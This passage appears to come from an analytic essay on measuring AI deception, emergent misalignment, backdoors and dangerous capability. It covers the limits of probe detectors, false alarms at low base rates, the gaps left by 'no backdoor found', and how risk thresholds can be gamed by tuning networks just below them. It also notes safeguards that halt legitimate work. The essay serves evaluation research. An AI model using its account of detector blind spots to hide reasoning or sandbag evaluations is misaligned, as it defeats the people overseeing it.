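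The same group reported that the change could be abrupt. They trained a very small addition to a network's weights and tracked its direction during training. The direction turned sharply within a short period, and misaligned behaviour appeared at about the same time. The behavioural change was clearest when they amplified the addition's effect, so the amplification may account for some of the sharpness.

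In other results, misalignment looks gradual. A network that gives misaligned answers to a fifth of the questions answers the rest acceptably, so calling the whole network "misaligned" hides most of its behaviour. Wang and colleagues also mixed correct and incorrect training examples in different proportions. The share of incorrect examples needed to produce misaligned answers ranged from a quarter to three quarters, depending on the subject. The toxic persona feature became more active at lower shares, in some cases before the tests found any misaligned answers. Training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to make a misaligned network behave well again.

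Like blood pressure, the activity of the persona feature can rise smoothly and still help to explain many different symptoms. On this reading, emergent misalignment has a shared cause but no natural boundary, and the apparent threshold depends on how many questions the evaluator asks and how severe an answer must be to count.

The word "persona" also doesn't specify the kind of cause. The network may have acquired harmful aims, or it may be predicting what an unpleasant character would write. Smith and colleagues raise the same difficulty about deception, since a network that plays a liar may be following what it processes as an instruction. The persona feature experiment shows that the feature influences the answers, but not which description is correct.

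### The comparison with talking apes

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute warned that researchers attribute such states to networks too readily. They compared research on scheming, in which a network secretly pursues its own aims, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers reported impressive examples of chimpanzees using signs. But when Herbert Terrace's team reviewed recordings of a chimpanzee named Nim, they found that many of his signs copied what his teachers had just signed. Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming, like the ape research, is too quick to see human traits, relies on anecdotes and lacks a clear theory.

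The probe studies report results for hundreds or thousands of answers, so they avoid the criticism about relying on anecdotes, but they are more vulnerable to the other two. Researchers name a probe after the labels they put on its training data, and a high AUROC does not show that "deceptive" or "aware of the test" is the right name for what the probe detects. In Devbunova's result, a simple cue accounted for behaviour that had seemed to show understanding, which closely parallels Terrace's explanation of Nim's signs.

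Defenders of intentional language reply that it works. A programmer who says that a network "thinks" the project uses a different software tool can often correct the problem by adding a sentence to the prompt. *A problem to solve before building a deception detector* repeats the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example that if Martians invaded, people would do well to treat them as having beliefs and plans, even without knowing anything about their insides. These are good reasons to use the words for prediction, but they don't show that each word picks out one mechanism, and a detector that reads activations depends on the mechanism.

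Researchers could avoid the dispute by measuring only behaviour. Smith and colleagues mention counting false statements regardless of what the network believes, or checking whether its behaviour changes when the signs of a test become more obvious. Both are easier to measure than deception, but neither can replace it. A count of false statements would not distinguish lies from honest mistakes, and would miss deception by omission, such as a car seller saying nothing about faulty brakes.

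## What the answer changes for detection and classification

If an evaluator adds up each network's scores on the attack-code tests in the worked example and calls every network above the midpoint "skilled", the labels can be almost perfect when the networks fall into two classes, but one in ten can be wrong when skill follows a bell curve. Any two tests correlate at 0.5 in both cases.

### The same tests under two structures

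In the two-class version, the classes average +1 and −1 on each test, so the sum of four tests averages +4 or −4, with a standard deviation of 2 within each class. The midpoint is two standard deviations from either average, so 2.3% of each class falls on the wrong side. With nine tests, the distance grows to three standard deviations and the error rate falls to 0.13%.

In the continuous version the evaluator has to choose a cut-off, and the median is the obvious choice. A mistake is now a network whose true skill lies on one side of the median and whose total score lies on the other. The error rates for k tests are:

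$$\text{two classes: } \Phi(-\sqrt{k}) \qquad\qquad \text{continuum: } \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

| Number of tests | Wrong with two classes | Wrong with a continuum cut at its median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 25% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 14.8% |
| 9 | 0.13% | 10.2% |
| 100 | practically none | 3.2% |

Six tests are enough to bring the error rate below 1% if there are two classes. With a continuum it takes more than 1,000.

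The difference comes from the networks near the cut-off. Nine tests misclassify a network whose skill is exactly one standard deviation above the median only 0.13% of the time, as in the two-class version. But on the continuum, about a fifth of networks lie within a quarter of a standard deviation of the median, where the two-class version has none. If a network is a tenth of a standard deviation above the median, nine tests misclassify it 38% of the time.

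Mistakes on a continuum are usually smaller, though. With nine tests, the average misclassified network is 0.2 standard deviations from the median, so it differs little from networks just across the median. An evaluator who wants a rough ranking may not mind such mistakes, but they matter more if a developer's permission to release the network depends on the label.

The position of the cut-off also matters more on a continuum. If the evaluator raises the cut-off from an average score of 0 to 0.2, the share of networks counted as "skilled" falls from 50% to 49.6% in the two-class version, but to about 42% on the continuum. For a similar reason, *Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents* warns against comparing how common a condition is in different groups. The study found that a lack of guilt and empathy varies by degree among teenagers, although the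 American diagnostic manual treats it as present or absent.

Kearns suggests that, by the law of large numbers, many separate measurements can make up for the faults of individual benchmarks. That works only for faults that differ from test to test. If answers in a particular format score higher on all the tests, and this adds a shared error with variance 0.2, the error rate on the continuum will not fall below about 13%, however many tests are used.

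### When the condition is rare

Even if deceptive responses form a real class, many of a detector's alarms will be false when such responses are rare. Suppose that 1% of a network's responses are deceptive, and that a detector catches 95% of these but also flags 1% of the honest ones. Out of 10,000 responses, it flags 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and 99 of the 9,900 honest ones, so just over half of its 194 alarms are false. If only one response in 1,000 is deceptive, about 91% of the alarms are false.

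Researchers can easily miss this problem if they test detectors on equal numbers of honest and deceptive examples, where 99% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. AUROC doesn't reveal the problem either, because it doesn't depend on how common deception is.

A second detector with the same error rates could check each alarm. If its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, it would confirm about 90 of the 95 true alarms and only one of the 99 false ones. But two probes that both react to the format of a prompt would tend to make the same mistakes, so the second would help very little.

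OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra may interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work and tasks with no obvious connection to security. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), ChatGPT users may have to review a flagged action, while for developers using OpenAI's API the task stops. If attackers are a tiny minority of users, many of the interruptions will be false alarms even with accurate safeguards.

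### Choosing a detector

If deception were a single kind with one mechanism, one detector could be enough. Researchers could train it on whichever cases were easiest to produce. A model organism would be a fair test of the detector as long as its deception used that mechanism. People would still mislabel some examples, but better evidence could correct those labels.

The same reasoning applies to a report of "no backdoor found". Suppose 1% of networks have a backdoor, all backdoors leave the same trace, and a detector for that trace has the error rates given above. If the detector finds nothing, the probability of a backdoor falls from 1% to about 0.05%.

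If the category is mixed, as the uneven transfer of probes suggests for lies, researchers need several detectors, and the false alarms add up. Five detectors that each flag 1% of honest responses will together flag about 5% if their mistakes are independent. To keep the total at 1%, each could flag only about 0.2%. Labels should also record the type of case, such as "omission" or "fabrication on instruction", and each type needs its own model organisms.

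If backdoors are a mixed category, "no backdoor found" is much weaker evidence that a model has none. If detectors catch 95% of one half of all backdoors and miss the other half entirely, a negative result lowers the probability of a backdoor only from 1% to about 0.5%. Inspectors should therefore report which types of backdoor they looked for. They usually won't know what share of all backdoors these types make up, so they can't calculate the probability that the model still has one.

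Smith and colleagues describe how one label can cover different kinds of response. If researchers label a response deceptive only if the network's written reasoning states an intention to deceive, they will label deceptive responses without such a statement as honest. A detector could do well on this test only by recognising written intentions, and fail if a network stopped writing them down.

Researchers still need to check labels when they use model organisms. One technique is to train a network on documents about a fictional world, so that it acquires a false belief that the researchers chose. They could then tell whether it was lying about that belief. Smith and colleagues point out that the training sometimes fails, especially with implausible beliefs, so researchers must find out what the network believes. This is harder if they have also trained it to conceal the belief. Smith and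 colleagues suggest choosing beliefs that affect what the network does as well as what it asserts.

If the property is a continuum, the detector should report a score, and whoever uses the score should set the cut-off by the costs of error. Let p be the probability that a network with a given score is dangerous. Ignoring it costs p × C_miss on average, where C_miss is the cost of missing a dangerous network. Raising an alarm costs (1 − p) × C_false, where C_false is the cost of a false alarm. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

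$$p > \frac{C_{false}}{C_{false} + C_{miss}}$$

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the evaluator should raise an alarm whenever the probability of a dangerous state exceeds 1%. This rule applies to both real classes and continua, but with a continuum someone must also decide how much of the property counts as dangerous.

If a property is continuous, labellers should rate how strongly each example shows it, and should include half-truths and other intermediate cases. Model organisms should also range from mild to severe, since a detector that separates only the extremes may fail near the cut-off, where most mistakes occur. The callous-unemotional traits study concludes, more hopefully, that researchers can learn about a continuous condition from people who have it mildly. If deception is continuous, researchers may likewise learn about severe cases from mild ones in today's networks.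 In that case, evaluators should report the score, its margin of error and the cut-off, instead of "no deception found".

When nobody knows the structure yet, evaluators should at least keep the original scores, because they can turn scores into yes-or-no labels later but can't recover the scores from the labels.

### Levels set by companies and regulators

Companies and governments already sort networks into official risk categories. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that could create new risks of severe harm. It classifies a network as High if the network could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and as Critical if it could introduce unprecedented ones. Each level commits the company to certain safeguards.

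For cybersecurity, a network is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days, flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about, "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

These conditions don't describe a natural boundary. "Many" and "hardened" are matters of degree, and there is no reason to expect a gap between networks that can break into a few protected systems and those that can break into many. The either-or form also allows different kinds of network into the same category. One network could qualify because it is good at finding flaws and another because it is good at planning attacks, and a safeguard that works on one might not work on the other.

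On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. "Could not rule out" describes the state of the evidence, not a third level between High and Critical. Evaluators should expect such uncertainty when a model is close to a threshold set along a continuum. It can also arise because showing that a model lacks a capability is harder than showing that it has one.

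OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, without waiting for certainty. This is reasonable if missing a Critical network would do far more harm than a few weeks' delay. The company therefore acts on weaker evidence than it requires for the Critical label.

By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws, but a perfect score shows only that the test was too easy to measure its full ability. OpenAI also worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new set of 20 more recent flaws. While working on these, Astra found and used two zero-days. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a protected browser and gained full control of a protected operating system. This is strong evidence of a dangerous capability, but OpenAI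 still had to use judgement to conclude that the capability extended to "many" critical systems.

OpenAI had rated the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol as High, and Astra did much better than Sol, but that isn't evidence of a gap between the two levels. A company releases only a few of the networks it trains, and checkpoints from Astra's own training might perform better than Sol but worse than the final Astra.

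The consequences of a risk level can also change when the networks don't. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously promised not to release anything above medium risk. Under the 2025 rules, it would consider releasing a high-risk network with suitable precautions, and even a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar, though the rival's release would not change OpenAI's network. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company was revising the rules again in August 2026.

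Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, may come closer to a real division. CB-1 covers help with known types of weapon, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. Repeating a published method and inventing a new one differ in kind as well as degree, and may depend on different mechanisms. But a "novel" weapon could be anything from a slight variation to something unprecedented, and the help a model gives also varies in degree. Evaluators also can't build the weapons to check, so they have to rely on indirect indicators.

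The European Union's AI Act uses the simplest threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose network poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Engineers estimate the total by multiplying the network's weights by its training tokens and then by six. A network with 100 billion weights and 16 trillion tokens comes to 9.6 × 10²⁴, just below the threshold, and 17 trillion tokens would put it just above. Nobody would expect the extra trillion tokens to create a new type of risk. The Act allows for this by letting developers contest the presumption and letting the European Commission designate networks below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

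In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare networks by another continuous measure, perplexity, or how badly a network predicts text. Its logarithm is the loss that Du and colleagues used to study sudden abilities. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw major new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits that they won't cross until they can monitor networks better.

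A limit on perplexity might track ability better than a limit on computing power. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who prefers it because much recent progress seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. However, perplexity depends on the text a network has to predict, and Microsoft's head of AI objected that different companies' scores aren't directly comparable (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*). Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score, so a limit would have to leave a margin for surprises.

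### For and against a fixed line

The best argument for a conventional line is that it makes people act. Without one, a company under commercial pressure can always say its latest network is only slightly more dangerous than the last. Many such steps could add up to a large increase in danger without any single step seeming to require new safeguards. OpenAI published its original framework in December 2023, well before any of its networks approached the Critical level, and that made the question of new safeguards harder to ignore when Astra did.

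Outsiders can also check whether a company has complied with a threshold if the threshold is clear enough. Limits on computing power are easy to check because a developer can estimate the amount before training begins and an inspector can compare the estimate with records. A threshold that refers to "many hardened systems" is harder to check, although it is closer to what people fear. It may therefore be best for regulators to use computing power to decide which networks need close examination, and capability tests to decide what safeguards those networks need.

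A fixed line also gives developers a reason to stay just below it. A developer could stop training at 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations, or tune a network to score slightly under the limit on a known test. Networks would then cluster below the line, and researchers using a taxometric test might mistake the resulting gap for a natural one. The scores would also become worse indicators of danger, because developers would be tuning networks to get particular scores.

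The other danger is false precision. If a network has an even chance of succeeding at each of 20 independent tasks, it will score between 30% and 70% in about 96% of repeated tests. A rule that treats 49% and 51% differently would then often classify the network by luck. A label can also suggest more than the measurement supports. The callous-unemotional traits study notes that "high-risk group" makes a condition sound more lasting than a position on a continuum does, and that such labels may lead courts to punish young people more harshly. Calling a network "safe" because it fell just short of a line could instead understate its risk.

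Medicine has faced similar problems with blood pressure. Doctors usually take several readings before they diagnose hypertension, which reduces the effect of chance. They also separate diagnosis from treatment. When American cardiologists lowered the threshold to 130/80 in 2017, they recommended drugs for patients between 130/80 and 140/90 mainly if those patients already had cardiovascular disease or a high overall risk of it. AI developers could similarly base safeguards on who has access to a network and which tools it can use, as well as on its capability level. OpenAI does some of this by limiting Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities to a group of testers.

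Cardiologists could set thresholds using trials that counted heart attacks and strokes in thousands of patients, but nobody has comparable data on the harm that networks cause at different levels of capability. Those who set thresholds for AI have to rely on threat scenarios and expert judgement, and should expect to revise the thresholds as evidence comes in. If they publish the original scores along with the level, others can work out how past networks would be classified under a new threshold.
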